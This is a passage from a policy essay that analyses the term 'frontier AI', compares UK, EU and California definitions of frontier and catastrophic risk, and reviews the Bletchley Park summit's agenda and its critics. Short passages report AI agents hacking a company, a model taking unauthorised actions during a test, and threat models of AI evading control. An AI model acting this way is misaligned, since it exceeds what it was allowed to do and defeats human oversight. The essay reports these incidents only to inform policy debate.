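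The emphasis on danger came in July 2023, with the paper by Anderljung and colleagues. By September the UK government had renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce. Nerlich compares the phrase "frontier AI" to the drawing that looks like either a duck or a rabbit, because the phrase can suggest pioneering work or a threat.

This is good evidence that OpenAI did not coin the words, but weaker evidence about who created the category. In the *China Daily* sentence, "frontier" describes scientific questions, and none of the early examples Nerlich quotes separates one group of models from the rest. Stilgoe could reply that the category regulators now use dates from 2023, and that OpenAI employees helped write the paper that defined it. But most of that paper's authors worked elsewhere, so "coined by OpenAI" would still be an exaggeration.

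### The case against the word

Some critics object to the colonial associations of "frontier." Schneier and Sanders (2024), in *How the "Frontier" Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI*, argue that the idea of a frontier gave white Americans a "permission structure" for taking land and exploiting people, and they see something similar in AI. They compare AI companies, which train models on copyrighted work without a settled legal right to it, to gold miners in 1840s California, who trespassed on public land and then staked private claims to its minerals. They also mention the Kenyan workers whom OpenAI paid little more than a dollar an hour to process training data, some of it extremely disturbing. In their view, frontiers make growth look harmless because the harm falls on other people.

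The complaints about labour and copyright are serious, but they don't depend on the word "frontier". Schneier and Sanders mostly criticise the idea of AI as new territory to conquer. The British government used "frontier" for models it thought needed more scrutiny, which is almost the opposite of giving permission. Schneier and Sanders themselves use the phrase "frontier AI models" when they discuss copyright. Their remedies, such as publicly owned models and ethical employment for data workers, would work equally well whatever the models were called. The Chinese officials and researchers in Nerlich's examples were probably not thinking of the American West.

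Helfrich (2024), in *The harms of terminology*, called for rejecting the term altogether. According to the summary by Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues (2026) in *A Frugal AI Framework for India*, the argument is that "frontier AI" is hype about something hypothetical and draws attention away from the actual harms of AI and towards existential risk.

Part of this argument is out of date, because the most capable models now exist and OpenAI agents hacked another company in 2026. But the point about attention could still hold, because a real danger can also crowd out other subjects. In reply to similar charges of hype and distraction, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anticipatory AI Ethics* defends some speculation about frontier systems, as long as it stays within what people can reasonably understand from present knowledge. That would allow a study of how next year's models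 might affect hacking, but probably not a detailed forecast for 2100.

Ravindran and colleagues at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras found no agreed definition of "frontier AI". They list definitions based on relative capability, capability together with danger, training compute, and a mixture of capability, size and compute. Their fifth entry, "hype", is a judgement on the term rather than a definition.

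Their own approach is for a public body to decide what it needs, ask whether it needs AI at all, and then choose the smallest model that is good enough. On this view, the frontier can be "the smallest or right-sized model that does the job". This makes sense for a country where access to computing power is the main constraint. It does not protect India from other countries' models, so Ravindran and colleagues advise India to adopt the defences that others develop against shared threats and to concentrate its own work on risks specific to India.

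A further objection is that "frontier" makes progress sound inevitable, since people expect a frontier to keep moving outwards. Müller and Spielkamp make this complaint about AGI, arguing that once people treat it as certain, the debate shifts from which kinds of AI society wants to how to control AGI. The complaint applies less well to frontier AI, because the usual definitions only compare models with one another, and some models would still be the most capable even if every developer stopped training.

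The term also directs attention to a few companies, several of which have adopted it. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* names Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic among them. This narrow focus has advantages for regulators. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that the law can cover a small number of developers without a large increase in government staff and expertise, and that society is likely to be least prepared for what happens at the frontier. But there is also a risk that ministers can easily end up consulting the same few companies they are meant to supervise.

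Anyone using a more neutral name would still have to decide which models it covers. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), which sets out how governments might regulate frontier AI, calls the scope of such rules particularly hard to define. The alternatives are hard to define too, since someone has to decide how broad the training data must be before a model counts as a foundation model, and the Commission had to add a numerical guide to "general-purpose".

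The broadest term, "AI", causes different problems. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (2026) argues that "AI" does not refer to any single kind of technology, so protests against "AI" make it sound like one powerful agent and help companies exaggerate what their products can do. The paper also claims that policies meant to govern "AI" will necessarily fail, which goes too far, because a law can cover AI in general and set different rules for different uses, as the EU's does. But the paper's argument is a good reason to prefer specific terms, and "frontier AI" is at least more specific than "AI".

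### A welfare-fraud system as a test

An invented example helps show how much of this dispute is about words. In 2014 a city buys a statistical model that scores benefit claimants on their risk of fraud. The model does nothing else and runs on an ordinary computer. Of the city's 100,000 claimants, 1,000 are committing fraud. The model flags 5,000 people, including 600 of the fraudsters. The other 4,400 have done nothing wrong, but the city stops their payments while it investigates.

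No definition of frontier AI covers a narrow, old system that causes harm. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) includes specialised models, AI agents and robots, and sets no compute threshold, but it still requires a model to be at the frontier of capability in its field. The term "foundation model" also excludes such a system, although the Ada Lovelace Institute is concerned about harms of this kind.

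Two American advocacy groups, the Consumer Federation of America (2025) and the privacy organisation EPIC, suggest a better starting point in an article, which is to begin each rule with an accurate description of a harm. Officials who worked this way would start with the stopped payments and then look for the cause. The groups write about "automated systems" and insist that there is no one thing called AI.

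| Term | Does it cover the welfare system? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI | No | The system is far from the best at anything |
| Foundation model | No | It has one use and narrow training data |
| General-purpose AI model, in the AI Act | No | It lacks significant generality |
| General-purpose AI, on the broad reading of 2023 | Possibly | Someone might adapt the statistical model to other high-risk uses |
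| High-risk AI system, in the AI Act | Probably | The category depends on use, and the Act lists decisions about public benefits |
| Automated system | Yes | The term does not depend on how advanced the system is |

*AI Safety is a Social Problem* (Coldicutt, 2023) reproduces the British hosts' official diagram of the summit's scope, which sorted AI by generality and potential harm. Frontier AI and narrow AI with "dangerous capabilities" were in scope, while low-risk narrow systems and less advanced foundation models were not. The welfare model would presumably have been excluded as low-risk because it has no dangerous capability. It does harm because the city uses its scores to decide who gets paid. This example supports the view of Coldicutt, founder of the British organisation Promising Trouble, who argues that AI safety is mainly about power and influence.

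The dispute over "frontier AI" is mostly about priorities, since AI in the welfare system would still have been off the agenda if the hosts had used "the most capable general-purpose models" instead. Words matter more in law, where a definition decides who has duties, but they can also shape what people expect a meeting to discuss. The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* argues that terms and framings can strongly affect policy agendas. At Bletchley Park, "AI safety" was arguably the more misleading term. Someone who had wrongly lost their benefits could reasonably have expected an "AI Safety Summit" to deal with their problem, while the title "Frontier AI Summit" would have made the narrower scope clear.

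Even a term that covers a system does not guarantee action on it. The AI Act's "high-risk" category probably covers the welfare system, but the EU postponed the rules for that category in 2026.

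## What counts as frontier risk

*Frontier risk* usually means severe harm that is most likely to come from the most capable models, chiefly through misuse or loss of control. For example, a model might help someone make a weapon. Leading models can also cause other harms, such as giving bad medical advice or using a great deal of electricity, so a government that has decided which models are frontier AI still has to decide which harms to address. People often use "frontier risk" interchangeably with catastrophic, existential or systemic risk, although these terms have different meanings.

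A *catastrophic risk* is a risk of very large-scale harm, whatever the cause. An *existential risk* threatens human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. *Systemic risk* has a special meaning in the EU AI Act. The legal text in *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) limits it to risks that come specifically from the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale through the companies that build on a model.

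Most of the dangers that worry governments fit several of these terms, but some invented examples show where they come apart:

- **Frontier risk.** Someone with no hacking experience uses a leading model to shut down one hospital's computers, and three patients die. The harm is severe but far too small to be catastrophic. It also stays in one place, although the model's ability to help hackers would be a systemic risk if many people could use it.
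- **Catastrophic risk.** A simple program that controls a dam's floodgates fails, and 500 people drown. No general-purpose model is involved.
- **Systemic risk.** A leading chatbot is such good company that millions of Europeans see less of their friends and become slightly more depressed. Nobody has misused the model or lost control of it, but the EU code gives public mental health as an example of what providers should consider.

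It is harder to find a purely existential example, because extinction would also be a catastrophe. The closest is probably what the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* calls overreliance, in which people gradually give AI more control over critical systems until they depend irreversibly on technology they do not fully understand. If the AI involved consisted only of ordinary narrow systems, neither "frontier risk" nor the AI Act's "systemic risk" would apply. California's legal definition of catastrophic risk might not apply either, because it requires a single disaster and there might not be one.

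The same paper concluded that there was too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from future frontier AI, though many experts thought such a threat very unlikely. To pose one, a model would have to gain some control over systems such as weapons or finance, then use them harmfully while defeating people's attempts to stop it. Most frontier risks are much less extreme, so a summit on frontier risk does not necessarily focus on extinction.

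### The British scope paper

The UK government narrowed the agenda for the Bletchley Park summit by choosing which AI systems and which harms it would cover. Under the official diagram of the summit's scope, a narrow system such as a model for bioengineering could qualify if it was dangerous, but a general-purpose model behind the frontier could not, no matter how much harm people did with it.

Within that scope, the UK government chose to focus on misuse and loss of control. Misuse included biological and cyber attacks, the development of dangerous technologies and interference with critical systems. The paper referred to combating misuse by "non-state actors", a term that fits criminal gangs better than governments that use AI to spy on their own citizens. Loss of control was the risk that an advanced system might not follow human values and intentions.

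This agenda was far narrower than the paper's definition of AI safety, which covered even accidental harm to a single person. Misinformation, bias and mass automation all fit that definition, but the government left them to international forums, including the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI, the Council of Europe and the G7's Hiroshima AI Process. The government said it did not mean to minimise these harms and accepted that frontier models could cause them too.

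The UK government's longer discussion paper for the summit added a third heading, "societal harms", which covered false information, job losses and bias. This heading overlaps with misuse, because the government put the accidental spread of false information under societal harms and deliberate disinformation under misuse. A fake video of a minister could therefore belong under either, depending on whether the person who shared it knew it was fake.

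In the discussion paper, loss of control also covers more than the phrase suggests. An AI system might actively seek influence, which would require both a disposition to reduce human control and the ability to overcome countermeasures. People might also hand over important decisions voluntarily, because AI is cheaper or their competitors are doing it. The paper's examples of "misaligned" systems already in use include medical algorithms that misdiagnose patients. It also describes discrimination by a biased model as a kind of alignment problem, since the developers did not intend it. If loss of control includes all of this, it covers much of what the scope paper left to other forums.

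### Later definitions and lists

The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul each promised to set their own thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless reduced, rather than agreeing on a list of harms. According to the text in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, they would explain how they had chosen the thresholds, give examples of intolerable situations, and take advice from trusted outsiders, including their home governments where appropriate. The UK government announced that a company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the model's risks below its thresholds.

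This flexibility probably made it easier for 16 companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East to sign the same text. It also lets one company tolerate a risk that another finds intolerable. The governments in Seoul were slightly more specific. The UK government cited AI that could help build biological and chemical weapons as an example of the severe risks for which countries would develop shared thresholds. "Societal risks" appear in the company commitments only as a subject for research.

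The EU has a broad list of risks and a narrow one. The broad list is in a recital, an introductory paragraph that explains a law and helps courts interpret it. The European Commission's *Recital 110* mentions weapons, cyber attacks and models that copy themselves, but also harmful bias, disinformation, threats to privacy and chain reactions that could affect an entire city.

The narrow list is in the code of practice that providers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that providers must always assess four risks:

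- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

Manipulation is the main addition to the British agenda. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* describes it as strategically distorting the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

Providers must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The code's examples include discrimination, environmental damage, threats to economic security and the concentration of power. But a risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. A provider could conclude that discrimination is not a systemic risk because it also occurs with older models.

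The independent experts who led the drafting favoured this strict reading. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they asked the Commission to clarify that the duties apply only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities". They had assumed that 5 to 15 providers would have to meet these duties.

California's SB 53 is the only one of these texts that puts numbers on severity. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) gives the full definition. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes:

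- death or serious injury for more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of property

An earlier draft set the first figure at 100 people, according to the California Assembly. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out a cyber attack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or evades the control of its developer or user.

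If a gang directed a model step by step through a cyber attack that cost a bank $2 billion, the condition about oversight would apparently put the attack outside the law's definition, because people were supervising the model. Yet the British paper treats a criminal's use of AI for a cyber attack as a standard example of misuse. The law also excludes lawful activity by the federal government and information publicly available in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model.

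SB 53's reporting rules are narrow too. Developers must report a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. If nobody is hurt, they generally have to report a model's misbehaviour only if the model deceived them to get around controls, did so outside a test designed to provoke this, and did so in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This may help explain why California said that OpenAI agents' hacking of Hugging Face did not meet the law's reporting threshold.

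The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is meant to inform policymakers rather than to impose duties. Bengio and colleagues focus on "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of general-purpose AI. They do not limit these to misuse and loss of control, or set a minimum size of harm. Some of the risks have already caused documented harm, while others are uncertain but could be severe.

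The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) covered only general-purpose AI and did not try to assess all of its effects on society. The series' 2026 edition focuses more on the most capable systems. A list of harms based on likelihood would have been hard to agree on. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), some experts thought severe dangers to public safety could arrive within a few years, while others thought such risks were decades away.

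| Text | Harms included by name | Other harms | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK scope paper, 2023 | Biological and cyber attacks and other misuse; loss of control | Left misinformation, bias and mass automation to other forums | Most likely to occur at the frontier |
| Seoul company commitments, 2024 | None | Each company decides | "Severe" and "intolerable" |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber attacks; manipulation | Providers must look for further risks, including to rights and the economy | Specific to the most advanced capabilities, with a wide impact in the EU |
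| SB 53, 2025 | Expert help with weapons; cyber attacks and serious crimes by unsupervised models; evading control | Excluded | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident |
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | Emerging risks of any type | Excluded if they do not arise at the frontier | Arises at the frontier of general-purpose AI |

### A hiring tool that runs on a leading model

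Suppose 400 large employers use the same leading model to rank job applications, and it marks people down for taking a career break to raise children. Most of those affected are women. Because the employers all use the same model, if one unfairly rejects an applicant, the others probably will too.

The model was within the scope of the British diagram, but bias in recruitment was not on the summit's agenda. The discussion paper does name recruitment, under societal harms, as an area where bias can have profound consequences. One could argue that a biased model is misaligned and that its bias is a loss of control, but then almost any unintended behaviour would count as loss of control.

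The EU code is less clear. It includes discriminatory bias among the possible sources of systemic risk and treats a model's reach as relevant. However, much simpler software can also discriminate against mothers, so the risk does not seem specific to advanced capabilities. The best counterargument is that employers may trust a leading model with decisions they would never have given to a weaker one, in which case the model's capability is part of why the harm spreads.

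SB 53 does not cover this case, because the model has not done any of the three things on the law's list. The most suitable rules are probably the AI Act's separate provisions for high-risk uses, which from December 2027 will apply to software for screening job applicants.

### Election deepfakes made with an old model

Suppose a political group uses a three-year-old model to make hundreds of recordings in which a candidate appears to admit to taking bribes. The British tests give the opposite result in this case. The discussion paper classes deliberate disinformation as misuse, but the model is out of scope because it is behind the frontier.

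A better voice-cloning model might not have been in scope in 2023 either. The discussion paper classed the image generator DALL·E 3 as narrow AI and so did not cover it. A specialised voice-cloning program would presumably have been classed as narrow too. It could have been in scope only if the hosts had considered its capabilities dangerous, and their example of a dangerous narrow system was in bioengineering.

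Manipulating an electorate could fall under the EU code's fourth risk, but the code applies only to models with systemic risk. Even if the code covered the old model, the provider could argue that the danger was not specific to advanced capabilities. MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis* criticised an earlier version of the code for letting providers largely decide whether election manipulation had reached the necessary level. The final definition still uses general terms such as "large populations", so providers keep some of that discretion.

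There is good evidence that deception does not require a leading model. The UK government cited an experiment in which people could tell the writing of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, from human writing only about 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### A slow loss of jobs

The third case has no attacker and no obvious failure. In a country with 30 million workers, AI eliminates 300,000 jobs a year for five years, and the people who lose them do not find new ones. By the end, 1.5 million people are out of work. If each had earned $40,000 a year, together they lose $60 billion in wages a year.

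That is 60 times SB 53's figure for property damage, and it recurs every year. But lost wages are probably not property damage, and no single incident causes them. The British scope paper explicitly excluded mass automation. In one of the 2030 scenarios in the UK government's annex, many users consider AI "technically safe" because it does what its operators expect, while unemployment and poverty rise.

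Job losses might count as a systemic risk under the EU code, since it refers to economic security. If only the most advanced models could do the work, the harm might even be specific to their capabilities. But it would be very hard to say how much any one provider had contributed, since employers would use many models and make their own decisions about staff. The size of the problem is also uncertain. The discussion paper noted that new jobs might roughly offset those lost, as they had before 1980.

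### Severity, capability and the number of people affected

These cases are difficult because a harm can be serious in one respect and not in another. The three measures are severity (how bad the harm is for the people who suffer it), the number of people affected, and capability (whether a weaker model could have done the same thing). A pandemic that someone started with help from a leading model would count as a frontier risk by all three, provided that weaker models could not have given the same help. Almost any list of frontier risks would therefore include biological weapons.

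Job losses from AI would affect far more people than most cyber attacks and would be serious for each person, but several ordinary models might be enough to cause them. A discriminatory hiring tool affects many people, though less severely, and an old program could discriminate in the same way. An election deepfake may do very little harm to any one voter, but it affects the whole country if it changes the result.

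SB 53 measures harm by its severity and the number of people affected, but only within one event. If a model evaded its developer's control and caused an explosion that seriously injured 51 people, the harm would be large enough to count, but fatally bad medical advice that a chatbot gave to 5,000 people on different days would not. The EU code includes more factors, such as how fast a harm develops and whether it can be reversed. Slow job losses would score low on speed but could affect many people and be very hard to reverse. However, these factors only contribute to the assessment, and a harm must be specific to advanced capabilities to qualify.

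Capability is the only one of these measures that can change just because other models improve. When GPT-3 was new, only the best models could produce writing that people could barely distinguish from a human's. Cheap models can now produce such writing, so more people can use it for fraud or propaganda. When a capability spreads to cheaper models, the harm it enables can become more common and stop being a frontier risk. California's legislators anticipated part of this problem. In SB 53's findings, they wrote that models behind the frontier might one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state might then need another law.

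## The case for limiting a summit to frontier risk, and the case against

The UK government left bias, misinformation and job losses off the main agenda at Bletchley Park, although it accepted that they were real harms. It explained why in a policy paper, a speech by the prime minister and a few remarks by the organisers. Put together, its reasons make an argument with five premises:

1. The worst harms from AI are most likely to come from frontier models.
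2. These harms cross borders, so no country can deal with them alone.
3. AI is advancing too fast for governments to wait.
4. Other international forums and national governments are already handling the other harms.
5. About 100 people can hold a focused discussion and reach agreement, whereas thousands cannot.

Someone could accept that frontier risks are severe, international and urgent and still want the summit to spend some time on hiring software. The case for leaving out such subjects therefore depends mainly on the claims about other forums and the size of the meeting, which are the weakest of the five.

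### Where the worst harms come from

The UK government wrote that a small set of harms was "most likely to be realised at the frontier". In 2023 this was largely a prediction. There is much more evidence now, most of it about hacking, and some of it supports the prediction while some counts against it.

In November 2026 the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that advises organisations on computer security, reported "a marked rise" since September in cyber attacks that used AI. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the agency said attacks had become cheaper largely because of widely available hacking software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, and standard security practice could have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.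 A summit about the world's most capable models would have done little to protect companies against lapses such as failing to cancel an old access key.

This counts against the premise, though less than it first appears. The resellers sell unauthorised access to companies' models, some of which may be frontier models. Cheap open models can also do what only the best closed models could do a few months earlier. The AI Security Institute measured this delay in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The institute gave GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, 70 short hacking tasks and a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. On the simulated attack, it matched one that was almost seven months older. For most of 2025,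 the gap had been six to ten months.

AISI treats the gap as time for defenders to prepare with the best closed models before attackers have similar abilities without the safeguards. The abilities also get cheaper as they spread. A long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2.

Meanwhile, frontier models have become better at hacking. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported in December that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated network in every completed run. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. AISI had not deliberately planted a way in, so the models had to find their own. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). It also lists reasons for caution: AISI had switched off the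 model's safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Even so, the NCSC, which had just traced attacks to cheap models, wrote in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that frontier progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

There is less evidence about loss of control, but AISI (2026) reported in October that during a test a leading model had taken unauthorised actions against people outside the test, although no harm resulted.

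The premise is therefore more convincing as a claim about where dangerous abilities first appear than about where most of the damage happens. If open models stay four to seven months behind, one could match the December result by about the middle of 2027, although AISI warned that its estimate does not predict whether they will keep up with the latest jumps. This delay is a good reason for governments to discuss frontier models early. It is also a reason to invite people who do not build them, such as those who run hospital networks or maintain widely used software, because they have to use that time to prepare.

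### Borders and speed

In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, given six days before the summit opened, Rishi Sunak (2023) said Britain needed other countries, including China, at the meeting because "AI does not respect borders." But ordinary harms cross borders too. A company can sell the same biased hiring tool to employers in 30 countries, and a fake video can reach voters anywhere.

A defender of the summit could answer that the test is whether a country can protect itself. France can protect job applicants from a biased hiring tool by banning it, whatever other governments do, but no French law can stop someone abroad from using a model to design a pathogen that later spreads to France. Openly released models are similar, because nobody can withdraw them afterwards. The answer works well for these examples but less well for cyber attacks, since ordinary precautions at home would have stopped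 nearly all those the NCSC saw. By the same test, false information from abroad has a good claim to a place on an international agenda, yet the government left misinformation to others.

Of these claims, the one about the speed of AI progress has the most support from later evidence. The UK government warned in 2023 that models "many times more powerful" might arrive soon. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* later found that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. At that rate, performance in those areas would have grown about 23-fold in the three years after Bletchley Park. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, said of AI's effect on cyber security that "the timeline is not years, it is months" (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

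But someone who has wrongly lost their job or benefits can't wait either. Critics could also point out that the government did not treat frontier AI as an emergency. Sunak said the extinction of humanity was not something people "need to be losing sleep over right now", and that Britain would not "rush to regulate". He asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand.

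It was reasonable to build expertise before writing laws. The government had put £100 million into a taskforce on AI safety, and Sunak announced in the same speech that it would set up an institute to test new models. But that work could go on all year, regardless of what ministers discussed at a two-day summit in November. Fast progress is also a poor reason to rely on summits, because if performance doubles every eight months, it will quadruple in the 16 months between the New Delhi and Geneva meetings.

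### Other forums

The UK government wanted the summit to be "complementary and not duplicative". For the other harms it relied on domestic policy and four forums: the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), the Global Partnership on AI, the Council of Europe and the G7's Hiroshima AI Process.

Work elsewhere on bias does not seem a good reason to have dropped it from the summit, because the G7's Hiroshima process was also working on advanced AI. On 30 October 2023, two days before the summit, the G7 published guiding principles for organisations that develop the most advanced systems. The UK government did not think this overlap was a reason to drop frontier AI from its own meeting.

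The forums also had fewer members than the summit needed. China and most developing countries belong to none of the four. Sunak argued that there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without trying to engage all the leading AI powers. If that is true for biological weapons, it is presumably also true for disinformation and surveillance.

The second part of the government's answer was its domestic policy. In *Government – and society – must be ready to adapt to artificial intelligence*, written for the Institute for Government, a British think tank, Gill and Shepley (2023) said the government should devote "much greater attention" to preparing for AI's impact at home. The government had published a white paper on AI regulation, but Sunak's promise not to rush to regulate applied to everyday uses of AI as much as to frontier models.

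The best evidence for the government's position came after the summit, in 2024, when the Council of Europe opened a binding treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law for signature, and the United Kingdom signed it. At least one other forum had therefore done serious work on the harms that the summit set aside, and no two-day meeting could have drafted such a treaty. The Bletchley Park summit did not have to solve those problems, but that does not mean leaders were right to leave them off the agenda.

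### A small meeting

Matt Clifford, who helped organise the summit, said it was limited to about 100 people because Bletchley Park is a small venue and he wanted a tightly focused meeting. UKTN reports that he contrasted it with huge conferences such as COP, the annual UN climate talks. In the end, about 150 representatives came, according to the UK government's closing statement.

Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit Day one* reports that Clifford later called it "remarkable" to have got China to attend, and 28 countries and the EU to sign a declaration, after only ten weeks of work. This was a diplomatic achievement, but the size of the meeting probably doesn't explain it. The governments published the declaration on the first day, so officials must have settled nearly all of the wording beforehand. Participants made less progress on what they had to work out at the meeting itself. They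 raised "a number of more ambitious policies" and agreed to return to them at later summits.

Ministers and rival companies may speak more frankly in a small meeting, so limiting attendance can still be useful. But a limit on numbers does not determine who should attend or what they should discuss. Adding five seats for trade unions and people affected by automated decisions would have raised attendance only from 150 to 155.

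Ciaran Martin, a professor at Oxford and the first head of the NCSC, defended the summit in University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes* (2023) by arguing that the alternative was no event, "not a better event". He may have been right, since no other government had offered to bring these countries and companies together so quickly. His argument is a good defence of holding the summit but a weaker one of its guest list, because the organisers could have invited a few more people without putting the event at risk.

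### The open letter of 30 October 2023

Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners published an open letter to Sunak. Three British groups coordinated it: the TUC, a federation of 48 trade unions; Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI; and the Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights.

The signatories included the human rights organisations Amnesty International, Liberty, Access Now and Privacy International, as well as Consumers International, the children's rights group 5Rights, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute. Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’* also lists the Open Data Institute, the machine-learning professor Neil Lawrence and Tabitha Goldstaub, a former chair of the government's AI Council.

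Of the signatories, the unions represented the most people. The International Trade Union Confederation represents 191 million people in 167 countries and territories, the European Trade Union Confederation 45 million, and the American federation AFL-CIO 12.5 million. These figures overlap because national federations often belong to international ones, and the federations did not ask each member about AI summits. The signatures therefore show that the complaint had broad institutional support, but not that 191 million people agreed with it.

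The signatories wrote that the summit had marginalised "the communities and workers most affected by AI" and that the involvement of civil society had been "selective and limited". They called the summit "a closed door event" that focused too much on speculation about remote existential risks from frontier systems built by "the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". They argued that for millions of people the harms of AI were already "felt in the here and now". Their examples were workers fired by an algorithm, people profiled unfairly for loans, biometric surveillance, predictive policing, and small businesses and artists being squeezed out by large technology companies.

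They wanted people exposed to these harms to have "a powerful say and equal seat at the table", at the summit and in the work that followed. Cantwell-Corn, a campaigner at Connected by Data, went further in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* and called for a rethink of how governments make AI policy in general.

The criticism that the summit was held behind closed doors was mostly fair. Reporters had to leave the leaders' session after Sunak's opening remarks, according to a press pool report (American Presidency Project, 2023). The public could watch the keynote speeches online but not the discussions. The UK government and its partners did hold 24 events before the summit, and ministers went to most of them. Attendees raised deepfakes, discrimination, job losses and autonomous weapons, but they could only comment because the government had already fixed the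 summit's scope.

The word "selective" was also fair, because the government's published guest list included no trade unions. The list did include two of the signatories, the AI Now Institute and the Mozilla Foundation, so the government had not shut out all its critics.

The complaint about remote risks was less accurate. Sunak described losing control of a superintelligent AI as among "the most unlikely but extreme cases", and he mentioned it only after weapons, terrorism and crime. Some of what looked speculative in 2023 has since happened. A company that loses its data to an AI-assisted attack in 2026 suffers a present harm, as does a worker fired by an algorithm.

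The third complaint was the strongest, and the government did not really dispute it. Abby Burke, a policy manager at Open Rights Group, said in the group's *Letter to Rishi Sunak* that British public bodies were already using automated systems in ways that exposed people to "error and bias on a massive scale". In his speech, Sunak's first example of how AI could make the public sector more productive was "clamping down on benefit fraudsters", but he did not mention what happens to claimants whom such a system wrongly flags.

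The signatories also claimed that tackling present harms would lay the foundations for managing future ones. This is partly right, because rules on liability, independent audits and incident reporting would be useful for both a hiring tool and a frontier model. But a regulator skilled at finding bias in loan decisions will not learn from that work whether a model can help someone make a virus more infectious.

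### Kamala Harris's speech in London

US vice president Kamala Harris, an official guest at the summit, made a similar case in a speech at the American embassy in London on 1 November, the summit's first day. She joined the summit the next day. In *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Harris (2023) accepted that AI-enabled cyber attacks and biological weapons were profound threats that demanded global action. She then asked whether other harms might feel just as existential to the people who suffered them.

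Her examples were an older person who loses a healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes, and a young father who is imprisoned because facial recognition misidentified him. She added that disinformation could be an existential threat to democracy, and concluded that AI safety had to cover "the full spectrum of AI risk".

Harris's play on "existential" is good rhetoric but a weak argument, because losing a healthcare plan and human extinction differ in scale, even if both feel existential. She did not need it, since the British government's definition of AI safety was already about as broad as hers. She and Sunak largely agreed on what "AI safety" meant but disagreed about what an international meeting on it should discuss.

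Harris, unlike the letter's signatories, could announce policies. She said the United States would set up its own AI Safety Institute. She also said 30 countries had joined an American commitment on the responsible use of military AI, a subject the summit excluded. Ten philanthropies had promised an initial $200 million for work that included protecting workers' rights and preventing discrimination.

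A White House official told reporters that one aim of the speech was to urge other countries to address the full spectrum of risk, according to the American Presidency Project (2023). Another aim was probably to remind them that the United States led on AI. Jersey Evening Post's *Vice president Harris sets out measures* noted that Sunak had called the summit to win Britain a major role in international AI regulation, while Harris stressed that the United States would keep its leading role. The speech did not change the summit's scope, which the hosts had published weeks before, but it made the narrow agenda look like a British choice rather than one all the allies agreed on.

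### What people discussed at Bletchley Park

The summit's first day consisted largely of eight roundtables. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summarises each roundtable in a few points that officials discussed with its chair. The summaries leave out who made each point and how long participants spent on it, so they are better evidence of which subjects came up than of how much attention each got.

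| Roundtable | Subject | One of the points in the summary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Misuse | GPT-4 and similar models make attacks slightly easier for less skilled people |
| 2 | Unpredictable advances | Nobody can withdraw a dangerous open model after its release |
| 3 | Loss of control | Current models pose no existential risk, but future ones might |
| 4 | Effects on society | Frontier AI threatens democracy, human rights, fairness and equality |
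| 5 | Developers | Companies must improve their safety policies within months |
| 6 | National policymakers | Governments should address existing risks as well as emerging ones |
| 7 | International community | Countries should share AI's benefits in ways that narrow global inequalities |
| 8 | Scientists | The public needs a hearing, and power could become too concentrated |

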